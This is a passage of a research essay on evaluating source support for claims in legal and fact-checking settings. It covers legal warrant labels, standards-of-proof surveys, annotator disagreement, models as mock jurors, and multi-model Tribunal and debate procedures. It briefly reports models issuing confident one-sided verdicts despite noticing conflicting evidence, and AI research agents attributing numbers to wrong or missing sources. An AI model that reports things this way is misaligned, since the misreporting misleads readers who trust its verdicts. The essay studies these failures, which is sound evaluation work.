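Taranukhin and Shwartz define seven support labels:

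| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the case meets its conditions | A rule gives the exact deadline for this court and type of party |
| Inferential support | The source licenses the claim through an explicit legal inference | A deadline covers federal agencies, and a definition includes the user's opponent |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim or one part of it | A rule gives the ordinary deadline but not the exception for agencies |
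| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Current law rejects a test that the answer treats as controlling |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | A government FAQ describes appeals but gives no deadline |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply to this place, date, court or stage, or lacks the necessary status | An answer uses a California trial order as controlling law in British Columbia |
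| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the question | Courts disagree about how to read a new statute |

The evaluator separately records whether the system responded appropriately, for instance by narrowing its answer, asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise. The evaluator also records a separate risk weight for each claim. The error score is the total weight of the failed claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose an answer contains a deadline with a weight of 5 and five background statements with a weight of 1 each. If only the deadline fails, the error score is 50 percent, although five of the six claims passed.

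Under this arrangement, the support label doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. The threshold view bases its verdict on both the evidence and the stakes, so when a claim fails, a reader can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the stakes were high.

### A pilot with hand-written answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on six legal questions. They wrote 18 answers by hand, three per question, and extracted 42 claim-authority pairs. For each question, one answer applied a default rule, one was a refusal, and one went only as far as the law supported.

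The default answers failed the warrant test on five of the six questions. They passed on the question about an appeal against a private company, where the 30-day rule was correct. The little that the six refusals claimed was warranted, but they failed as responses because they withheld useful information. All six narrower answers passed every test.

These results follow from how the answers were written, so they can't show how often real models make such mistakes. Nor can they show whether evaluators could reliably extract the consequential claims from long, untidy model outputs, or whether the labels would change which of two systems looks better. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that the pilot shows only that the labels can be separated in practice. They propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 questions, outputs from several public systems and two annotators per item. They accept that their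 case would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed the outcome of an evaluation.

The pilot also shows a gap in one of the comparison measures, the check that sources exist. Two of the default answers, on a Supreme Court dissent and a housing deadline, name no source, and both pass because they don't name a fabricated one. A real system could pass every time by citing nothing.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to answer 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. Two legal experts checked whether each response got the law right, had suitable evidence and was right to answer at all. The basic system gave the correct answer 82.3 percent of the time, but only 58.7 percent of its responses met every requirement that applied to them. At least 71 of the 300 responses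 therefore had the correct answer but failed another requirement. Adding all of the study's safeguards raised accuracy only slightly, to 84.0 percent, but raised the share of responses that met every requirement to 82.3 percent.

The study supports the prediction that accuracy misses serious failures in legal answers. It does not test the seven labels or show how many of those failures a good citation checker would have found.

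### Why legal warrant does not fit the bridge claim

Legal warrant works because some legal sources create the facts they describe. The appeal deadline is 60 days because a rule sets it. A weather log, by contrast, is only evidence that a storm happened, and it may be wrong.

The town's documents also aren't ranked the way courts and statutes are. The closure notice can't overrule the engineer's note, and neither is binding on what damaged the bearing. An evaluator could still ask whether each document is current and concerns the right bridge, but those are ordinary questions of relevance. The framework would apply to a different claim, such as "The town engineer may close a bridge without a council vote", because a bylaw could grant that power.

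Even in legal cases, citing a legal authority does not prove the facts needed to apply it. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) sets the deadline if a federal agency is a party, but someone must still show from the record that an agency was a party.

### Recording kind and strength together

Defenders of legal standards can accept much of this criticism and reply that the kind of support and its strength are different things, and that neither determines the other. The kind of support is how a claim relates to its source, and the strength is how far the evidence justifies accepting the claim. For example, an induction from two closures after storms is the same kind of support as an induction from forty, but much weaker.

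A claim can nearly copy its source and still be too strong. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a passage suggests that men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague, and the claim that cites it drops the "may". An annotator asked only what kind of support the passage gives could call the claim a paraphrase and miss the change.

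Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice such changes. They paired 198 passages with two claims each, one that fitted the passage and one that was slightly too strong. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, scored the claims separately. When asked about support in general, the models scored the fitting claim no higher than the overstated one in 47.2 percent of comparisons. When asked about strength, this fell to 24.5 percent. Listing the types of overstatement did not reduce the rate further, and a list of irrelevant criteria raised it to 50.9 percent. An evaluator who wants to know about strength should therefore ask about it directly.

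Legal theorists also treat the standard of proof as only one part of assessing evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the value of a single item, the sufficiency of all the evidence, and its completeness. Haack's own theory of legal proof similarly combines how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how secure that evidence is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence is available. On her account, weak evidence may justify neither a claim nor its negation. Probabilities can't represent this directly, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add to 1.

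For the bridge, an evaluator could record both the kind of support and the highest standard of proof that each statement meets, using the comparison of rival explanations and placing the burden on the model:

| Statement | Kind of support | Three documents | With the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm hit on Monday night | Paraphrase | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Storm damage closed the bridge | Induction | Preponderance | None |
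| Storm damage may have closed the bridge | Induction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |

No document states that "storm damage closed the bridge," so the claim is not a paraphrase. All three documents could be accurate and the claim still false, so it is not a deduction either. An annotator could call it support that depends on an assumption, by adding the premise that storm damage must explain any closure the morning after a storm. But adding a premise can turn any induction into a deduction, so the scheme needs a rule for when to add one.

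Finding the schedule does not change the kind of support, even though the claim no longer meets any of the standards. Sarkar and colleagues leave open how to represent conflicting evidence. The strength columns show the change, but they don't show that checking the first statement takes one glance at the weather log, while checking the second requires reading every document.

Recording both labels takes more work. If an evaluator can record only one, the choice depends on who will use it. A person who intends to check the sources gains more from a label for the kind of support, because it shows where to look. Software that has to keep or delete each claim needs a verdict, and therefore a standard of proof.

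## Whether people and models apply graded standards consistently

A grade such as "preponderance" is useful only if different evaluators would give it to the same claims. Two people who read the three documents about the bridge could disagree over "Storm damage closed the bridge" because they read the evidence differently and reach different probabilities. Or they may both put the probability at 0.8 but disagree about whether that is enough for the grade. Setting a numerical threshold in advance removes the second kind of disagreement but not the first.

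### The numbers judges and jurors attach to the standards

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated six legal standards into percentages. The standard deviation measures how far a typical answer was from the average.

| Standard | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (to stop someone briefly) | 42.1 | 22.5 |
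| Probable cause (to arrest or search) | 49.7 | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4 | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability (for example, to detain someone before trial) | 55.3 | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4 | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1 | 7.0 |

The judges agreed most on the three standards that decide cases at trial. They differed much more on the three that judges apply alone before a trial, so the lawfulness of a police stop may depend on which judge hears the case. The judges were attending training conferences and were not a random sample. However, answers in surveys from around 1970 and from 1982 also averaged about 90 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

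*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports the full range of answers, which an average can hide, from about 350 judges, 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. The judges set the two main standards far apart, averaging 6.1 chances in ten for preponderance and 8.9 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors averaged 7.7 and 7.9, making the civil standard almost as strict as the criminal one.

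Based on these answers, the table gives the share of people whose own threshold the bridge claim would meet if everyone accepted the probabilities from the threshold calculation. Those probabilities are 0.8 for the three documents and 0.57 with the schedule.

| Standard | Probability of the claim | Judges | Jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.8 | 93% | 67% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.57 | 56% | 14% |
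| Beyond reasonable doubt | 0.8 | 31% | 43% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 0.57 | 1% | 19% |

The probability is the same for everyone in each row, so all of this disagreement comes from the threshold. About a third of each group required ten chances in ten to convict, a standard that no claim based on inference could meet.

A court can misjudge how much judges differ over what a standard of proof requires. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2004 decision in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C., cited Simon and Mahan's study and overturned a robbery finding. The only evidence was a witness who had rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The court wrote that very few judges, if any, would accept 80 percent as proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 31 percent of the judges in the study had put the threshold at eight chances in ten or lower.

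### Definitions in words and in numbers

The wording of a standard can change the threshold people apply. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson gave each of 200 British adults one of four definitions, two of them based on instructions that American states use. One of these describes proof strong enough that a reasonable person would be willing to rely on it in major personal decisions, and it produced an average threshold of 89 percent, with a standard deviation of 8. The other describes doubt that would make such a person hesitate, and it produced an average of 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.

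Much of that gap may exist because the question changed along with the definition. The first group stated how much proof would make them willing to find someone guilty, and the second stated how much doubt would make them hesitate. A person who answers "40 percent" to the second question may mean 40 percent doubt, not a 40 percent probability of guilt. Dhami and colleagues also had people rate how well each percentage fitted the definition. This brought the averages closer, to 95 and 79, but had the same ambiguity.

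Definitions that include a number seem to work better. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments on the three trial standards and reports that stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs, as intended, only when the definition gave a probability. This counts against the Supreme Court of Nevada's view that numbers would probably confuse jurors. It also gives evaluators a reason to write "at least 0.75" next to "clear and convincing" in their instructions.

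Asking people for a probability may make them more cautious. In Simon and Mahan's mock trial, 51 percent of jurors who gave a verdict before estimating the probability of guilt voted guilty, compared with 38 percent of those who made the estimate first. The figures for students were 20 and 9 percent. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

Instructions also need to state who has the burden of proof. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites a study of real jurors after their verdicts. Nearly a third wrongly believed that once the state had presented some evidence, the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence.

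### Reluctance to rely on inference

People are often unwilling to hold someone liable on circumstantial evidence alone, even when it is more reliable than direct evidence. This may be because they consider the claim less probable, distrust statistics, or think of more rival explanations. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) ran four experiments that controlled for these factors and still found the reluctance, which they call an anti-inference bias. *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* describes seven more experiments on the same effect.

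The bias amounts to a higher threshold for circumstantial evidence, which conflicts with the legal rule that direct and circumstantial evidence have equal standing. An annotator with this bias would grade an inferred claim, such as "Storm damage closed the bridge", below one that a document states outright, even after giving both the same probability. Asking annotators for a probability as well as a grade would reveal the bias.

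The effect may be weaker outside court. Zamir and Ritov, in *Loss aversion, omission bias, and the burden of proof in civil litigation*, argue that litigants tend to take the status quo as their reference point, so a verdict for the plaintiff looks like a loss imposed on the defendant. Accepting a claim about a bridge usually imposes no such loss, because there is no defendant.

### Disagreement in labeled data

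Researchers usually test evaluators against labels from human annotators, so disagreement among annotators affects the results. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for doubtful labels in 14 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a statement. They first discarded about 42 percent of the examples because a model judged the statements too vague to check. For example, a statement might begin with "This" without making clear what "this" refers to. After further filtering, 1,749 examples remained.

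Four language models then graded these examples. If a model contradicted the human label and three checking models found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers read the example. Of the 344 examples they read, they judged 159 to be ambiguous and 117 to be mislabeled. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The ambiguous examples make up 9.1 percent of the full set and the mislabeled ones 6.7 percent. Both percentages are minimums, because nobody reread the examples on which the models had agreed with the label.

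The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of the 344 examples. These were the hardest cases, and the readers had to agree on both whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in the example was debatable, so the figure does not describe ordinary claims.

The most common source of ambiguity, at 38 percent, was a document that left something out or mentioned it only indirectly. Vague wording accounted for 30 percent, background knowledge for 20 percent and numerical precision for 10 percent. In one case, the answer depended on knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. A rule of admissibility could settle that case by stating whether evaluators may use common knowledge from outside the document. A rounding rule could settle whether "1000" is supported when the document gives 1000.3. Neither rule would help when the document leaves out something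 essential. In that situation, the evaluator needs a standard of proof.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second of nine to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck scored 30.9 out of 100 and o1 scored 9.4. Leading models scored low partly because an example could enter the ambiguous set only if one of four mostly leading models had contradicted its label, so similar models were likely to contradict it too. For the same reason, the corrected ranking may favor models that resemble those four.

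The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rankings are out of date, but newer evaluators are tested against the same doubtful labels wherever researchers still use the old benchmarks. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models, a practical result that may outlast the rankings. Seo and colleagues suggest that a general instruction can't easily cover all the unusual cases.

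There is less evidence about labels for claims that are neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 if annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. AVeriTeC, the dataset with a label for conflicting evidence, has a kappa of 0.619 across its four labels. If annotators would agree on half the claims by chance, this means they agreed on about 81 percent.

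Xu points out that AVeriTeC gives no separate agreement figure for the conflicting label. Because most of its claims are labeled supported or refuted, annotators could agree well overall and still often disagree about which claims are conflicting. Xu planned an independent check of those labels but did not complete it. In the study of clinical guidelines, annotators mostly agreed with the evaluating model about partial support, but they checked only 70 verdicts.

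More annotators might not resolve the disagreement. Xu cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people continue to disagree about what a text implies even as researchers collect more ratings and vary the context. For claims that remain disputed, a benchmark could publish how many annotators chose each grade instead of a single correct answer.

### Probability words in language models

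If an evaluator reports its grades in words, readers need to understand those words the same way. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model converted 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100, ten times per expression. The researchers compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

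On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They also nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average combines two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean a chance near zero and another that takes it to mean about fifty-fifty. The models' average is close to the second group's.

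The models were more coherent than people in how they interpreted "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words were exact opposites, the numbers assigned to them would add up to 100. They added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more self-consistent but increased disagreement between them. An evaluator that grades a claim the same way every time may therefore still disagree with other evaluators. In another test, each model chose a word for a number and then, in a separate query, converted the word back into a number. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

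None of the 11 expressions is a legal standard, and the models saw each one without surrounding text. Context can strongly affect the number a model assigns. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. If an evaluator had this bias, its own knowledge would influence a grade that should depend only on the source.

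### Verdicts that models avoid

Some models can interpret a label correctly but use it too rarely. Xu's panel of three models from 2024 and 2025 picked a side on 18.7 percent of 150 conflicting claims from AVeriTeC. Xu then tested four newer models individually on the same claims. Mistral Small 4 picked a side on 21.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0 percent and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0 percent.

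The instructions for this test strongly encouraged the conflicting label by describing when to use it, giving three worked examples and telling the models not to force such claims into "refuted". When Xu used instructions that only named the four labels, the models picked a side on 59 to 64 percent of the claims. The detailed instructions helped considerably but did not solve the problem. They also reduced the number of one-sided claims that the models wrongly called conflicting.

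The models also picked a side on some claims that had too little evidence. The rate ranged from 8.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 28.6 percent for gpt-oss-120b, though the dataset contained only 35 such claims.

Xu next tested whether the models had failed to notice the conflict. In a separate query that did not mention verdicts, each model was asked whether the evidence contained important points on both sides and had to quote a passage for each side. Among the claims with conflicting evidence on which the models had picked one side, GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When their original verdict was one-sided and correct, they reported a conflict only 8 and 12 percent of the time, respectively. The test was not reliable for the other two models.

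In about two-thirds of these errors, the two models could read the evidence correctly when asked about it directly but did not apply the rule for turning that reading into a verdict. This does not prove that they noticed the conflict while choosing the verdict. Xu mentions one possible cause, a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

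As a possible remedy, Xu had the older models assess each part of a claim and used a fixed rule to choose the label. Accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 39 percent because the rule did not distinguish minor qualifications from important ones. Asking the newer models to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict worked better, reducing the error for three of the four. However, most of the strongest model's improvement came from labeling more one-sided claims as conflicting.

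The rates may not carry over to other settings. Xu turned off or minimized the models' reasoning where possible. gpt-oss-120b had the highest error rate on the first dataset but the lowest, 24.0 percent, on a second dataset built by combining contradictory versions of Wikipedia passages.

Prosecutors' decisions offer another test of whether models recognize insufficient evidence. Datasets of court judgments contain few cases with insufficient evidence, since prosecutors drop most of them before trial. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors to bring charges or drop the case. Prosecutors dropped cases because the evidence was insufficient, the suspect was not criminally liable, or a guilty suspect did not need punishment.

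Seven models predicted the decisions. The researchers scored each category with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases in that category and is usually right when it assigns a case to it. Insufficient evidence was the easiest of the three kinds of dropped case to recognize, with an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.42 and 0.39 for the other two. On insufficient evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63, while the small GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.02 because it almost never identified these cases correctly.

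More reasoning did not always improve scores. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4's score for insufficient evidence rose from 0.66 without reasoning to 0.77 with medium reasoning, then fell to 0.47 at the highest setting.

These scores measure agreement with prosecutors, who may be wrong or inconsistent. Some case descriptions did not adequately support the prosecutor's decision, so legal experts added details to them, which may have made the task easier than judging an unedited file.

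### Models as mock jurors

In mock trials, researchers can ask each participant for both a probability of guilt and a verdict, which lets them separate how strong participants find the evidence from how much they require to convict. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors*, repeated an earlier experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting, and collected 2,304 responses. The models gave a higher average probability of guilt than people had (63.6 against 58.8 percent) but convicted in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for people. On average, the models found the evidence slightly more convincing but applied a higher threshold for conviction.

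The models also rated guilt as more probable when the alleged victim had reported the assault sooner, whereas the delay had made little difference to people.

*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in verdicts between a model and people. In the case used, a masked robber fired a gun into the floor of a store, and an examiner compared the bullet with the defendant's gun. The researchers varied the examiner's conclusion in seven ways, included or left out a cross-examination, and gave half of the simulated jurors a scientific report that criticizes firearm analysis. GPT-4o answered each of the 28 versions 200 times and convicted in 9.4 percent of the 5,600 responses, compared with 50.4 percent for people in the original experiment.

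The probability ratings were much closer. When the examiner declared a match, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 59 to 63 percent and people's averaged 66 to 70 percent. GPT-4o rated the evidence as somewhat weaker, but the difference is too small to explain the large gap in convictions.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o applied a fairly steady threshold. If its ratings followed a bell curve, which they did not do exactly, a cut-off between 77 and 80 percent would produce the reported conviction rate for each of the five ways of declaring a match. People's average rating across all seven conclusions was about 63 percent and half of them convicted, which suggests a typical threshold near 63 percent. That is close to the 61 percent that 480 jury-eligible adults gave for the criminal standard in a 1996 experiment. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means about 90 percent, GPT-4o's threshold and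 people's were both too low, but GPT-4o's was closer.

The other changes affected how the model assessed the evidence. The cross-examination lowered its ratings of guilt and of the testimony's scientific credibility, and the critical report made it more cautious whenever the examiner declared a match. Similar shifts are likely when an evaluator gives a model background material along with the source.

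The 5,600 responses came from one version of one model, so they show how much GPT-4o varied, not how much models differ from each other. The two studies also don't show that models are generally reluctant to convict. Lu and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models specialized in law convicted innocent defendants in almost all of a set of invented cases.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026), hundreds of people rated how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the same evidence while playing jurors with the same demographic profiles. On average, Claude's ratings were 2.34 points lower than the human ratings, and Gemini's were 0.81 points higher. Because nobody gave a verdict, a stricter threshold for conviction cannot explain these differences.

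The models also predicted individual ratings poorly. Always guessing the human average would have given an error of 2.03 points, compared with 2.52 for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. Playing a role may have caused some of the error, so the models might agree more closely if asked for their own assessment.

The models in these three studies are now old. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) presents a newer test, JuryBench, which covers controversial criminal cases with emotional statements by the defendant. The simulated jurors tended to keep their first impressions, and their ideology or sympathy with the defendant influenced their decisions. An evaluator has no reason to give a model a juror's ideology but must present documents in some order. If first impressions persist, a model that reads the bridge's maintenance schedule first could grade the claim differently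 from one that reads it last. Repeating the evaluation with the documents in a different order would show whether this happens.

An evaluator can remove most differences in threshold by asking a model only for a probability and applying a fixed cut-off to the answer. This would have brought GPT-4o's verdicts in the firearm case much closer to those of the human jurors. It would not have helped with the confessions that Harrington and Stillwell used, where Claude's and Gemini's ratings differed by about three points on average.

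## Whether court-like procedures give better verdicts

A fixed cut-off cannot settle a disagreement about how strong the evidence is. Courts handle such disagreements by having one side argue for a claim, the other argue against it, and a judge or jury decide. Several evaluation systems copy this procedure with a language model in each role.

Court-like systems use far more computation than a single evaluator, so a small improvement over one would be weak evidence for the court-like design. A fair test gives every procedure the same evidence and compares the court-like one with other procedures that use the same amount of computation, such as asking one evaluator five times and taking the majority verdict. In the most closely matched test so far, a court-like procedure did no better than a majority vote.

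### How the Tribunal works

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, ran that test on a procedure they call a Tribunal. A hearing has five steps:

1. An Advocate and a Challenger read the claim and the evidence separately. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
2. Code checks that each quotation appears word for word in the passage it cites, and discards any that does not.
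3. An Auditor reads the remaining quotations in context and decides whether they show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. The Auditor cannot see which role offered a quotation or what that role said it shows.
4. Code admits a finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposed one and the quotations cover the whole claim.
5. Code derives the verdict. The claim is supported if the admitted findings all support it, refuted if they all refute it, and conflicting if they point both ways. If there are no admitted findings, the Tribunal abstains.

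A verdict issued with its admitted findings is called a certificate. Another model writes an explanation for it but cannot change the verdict.

The Auditor does not see earlier scores because they can influence a model. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which evaluating models moved toward a score they had already seen, even when instructed to disregard it.

The Advocate and Challenger may each argue for or against the claim. Their instructions differ in only one sentence, which tells the Advocate to find the strongest case and the Challenger to look for counterevidence and missing qualifications.

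The Tribunal's rules for admitting findings are also stricter than a court's. Its code accepts only direct and numerical inferences, so the Tribunal would almost certainly abstain on the claim "Storm damage closed the bridge", whatever the standard of proof. Circumstantial evidence could prove the same claim in court.

### Results on the same evidence

The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. For each claim, every procedure used the same packet of passages, usually eight. The packet contained both answers written by the dataset's annotators and passages written for other claims, and no procedure allowed searches for more.

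The researchers mainly used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior), and also tested a 27B version. The last column counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, as a rough measure of computation.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single 9B evaluator | 186 | 3,754 |
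| Vote of five by the 9B evaluator | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B evaluator, with Tribunal certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | about 21,000 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single 27B evaluator | 156 | 3,824 |
| 27B Tribunal alone | 156 | 16,709 |

In the combination, certificates replaced the evaluator's verdicts except where the Tribunal abstained. The combination and the vote each improved on the single evaluator by about three percentage points. Both gains are small, and the 95 percent interval for the combination's gain runs from zero to six points. The Tribunal alone did worse than the single evaluator and used more than four times as many tokens. Six versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right.

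Certificates also did some damage. In each of the six versions, they replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones.

Most of the earlier research that Pavlíček and colleagues review also finds little clear advantage for debate over simpler methods. One study found that a majority vote over the models' first answers accounts for most of the gain credited to debate. In another, which capped the number of reasoning tokens, a single call was the best system or indistinguishable from the best. A third found debate 1.3 points better than repeated sampling at equal cost, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

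### What the abstentions cost

The 9B Tribunal scored lower than the single evaluator because it abstained so often. It issued a certificate for 166 claims and was right on 130 of them, while the single evaluator was right on 121. It abstained on another 132. The researchers scored each abstention as "not enough information", which was correct for 34 of those claims, while the single evaluator was right on 63. The remaining two hearings failed to finish.

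The Tribunal also got none of the conflicting claims right, a category that is also difficult for single models. It can return a verdict of "conflicting" only when the Auditor accepts findings on both sides, which happened in two of the study's 958 certificates.

Accuracy may undervalue caution here too. The 9B Tribunal gave 36 wrong definite verdicts, compared with 50 for the single evaluator, but it abstained needlessly on 98 claims, compared with the evaluator's 60. The Tribunal would therefore be the better choice if a wrong verdict did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless abstention.

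However, a cautious single evaluator can achieve similar results. The 27B evaluator gave only 28 wrong definite verdicts and abstained needlessly on 113 claims. It took 123 seconds per claim, compared with 111 for the 9B Tribunal.

The models required different amounts of proof for a claim that two named men were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B evaluator accepted the claim, while the 27B evaluator answered "not enough information" because the names were missing. Adding roles did not remove this difference. The two Tribunal versions with a 9B Auditor accepted the claim, and the four with a larger Auditor abstained.

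The larger models may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers had developed the instructions with the 9B model. The instructions required evidence of the whole claim, and the larger models applied this requirement more literally than the annotators had. The study also used compressed models with their reasoning turned off, so the comparison between sizes may not hold in other settings.

The Tribunal abstained in some cases because of its rules of admissibility. For the claim that tourism forms 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained figures of 8.2, 10 and 10.9 percent. Three single evaluators refuted the claim, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In at least one version, the Auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not state a period. Across the versions, rules like this blocked 6 to 15 percent of proposed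 findings.

### The Auditor matters most

Changing the models that proposed findings made little difference. Versions with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 percent of claims. When the Advocate and Challenger stayed the same but the Auditor changed size, agreement fell to 72 to 75 percent. One version used a Challenger that had got only 99 claims right as a single evaluator, with no visible harm.

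This is because the design lets the Advocate and Challenger offer only quotations, so the verdict depends mainly on how the Auditor reads them. In effect, the Tribunal is a second evaluator that reads selected quotations without being told what they are supposed to show.

A second reading is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. The largest gain, ten points, came from combining the 27B evaluator with a Tribunal that had a 9B Auditor. Of the six versions, this one had errors least like those of the evaluator it corrected. Even so, the combination judged 186 claims correctly, the same number as the 9B evaluator alone.

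Choosing a model from another company did not guarantee different mistakes. Google's Gemma 4 31B and the 27B Qwen model were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two sizes of Qwen made less similar errors.

### What a checked quotation proves

In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, so a careful evaluator should usually abstain. The 9B evaluator gave definite verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38, a difference too small to be reliable. With a 27B Auditor, the Tribunal gave 25, but the 27B evaluator alone gave only 21.

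Between 63 and 81 percent of these verdicts matched the correct label, perhaps because some of the passages happened to be relevant or because the models already knew the answer. But some certificates relied on unrelated passages. One claim said that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated story named its source as a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and Challenger both quoted this as refuting the claim, and the 9B Auditor agreed. The quotation passed the check because it was genuine, and the Tribunal issued a certificate.

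GAVEL, a 2026 debate system by Ruoyu Xu, Gaoxiang Li and Victor Sheng, has the same limitation. As Pavlíček and colleagues describe it, the debaters must attach evidence to each part of a claim, and code checks the quotations. A model then chooses the evidence and the label. GAVEL's developers acknowledge that the check shows only that a quotation exists, not that it means what a debater claims.

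*Beyond fabrication* (2026) measured a similar problem with numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A check that only looked for a matching value in the results accepted 87 percent of the numbers whose stated source was wrong or missing. A stricter check of where each number came from was right about 95 percent of the numbers it approved, but it approved only about a third of all the numbers with a valid source.

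Checking quotations is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, catches invented quotations, and shows readers where to look. Readers still have to judge the reasoning, since a correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. In an earlier test by Pavlíček and colleagues, certificates corrected three of the single evaluator's mistakes, but two of those corrections relied on flawed reasoning.

### Debates with assigned sides

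*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DebateCV, which is closer to a trial than the Tribunal is because each debater has to defend one side. The two debaters see the same evidence and answer each other over one or more rounds. A Moderator then chooses one of AVeriTeC's four labels.

Debate usually made verdicts less accurate when the Moderator, the model that judges the debate, had no special training. He et al. tested four models as Moderator with three sets of evidence. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the same model was more accurate when it read the evidence itself and reasoned step by step. With one set of retrieved evidence, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right on 53.8 percent of claims as Moderator and 62.4 percent on its own.

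The main problem was too many neutral verdicts. The untrained Llama Moderator had a false positive rate of 25.0 percent for "not enough evidence" and 6.3 percent for conflicting evidence. He and colleagues suggest that the Moderator may have avoided contradicting either debater.

They then trained the Moderator on debates about 3,068 claims. Its accuracy rose to 72.8 percent, and the two false positive rates fell to 0.4 and 1.1 percent. A single evaluator built on the same model and trained on the same claims reached 70.2 percent. This is some of the best evidence for debate, but a debate takes more model calls than a single evaluator, and the researchers did not test a vote among several trained evaluators.

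Much of the improvement also depended on the training data. The untrained Moderator misjudged 936 of the training claims, so GPT-4o wrote explanations of how the correct verdicts followed from those debates. Without these examples, the trained Moderator reached only 63.0 percent, about the same as an untrained single evaluator.

As with the Tribunal, the models that argued mattered little. Accuracy stayed between 71.8 and 72.8 percent with three different models as debaters.

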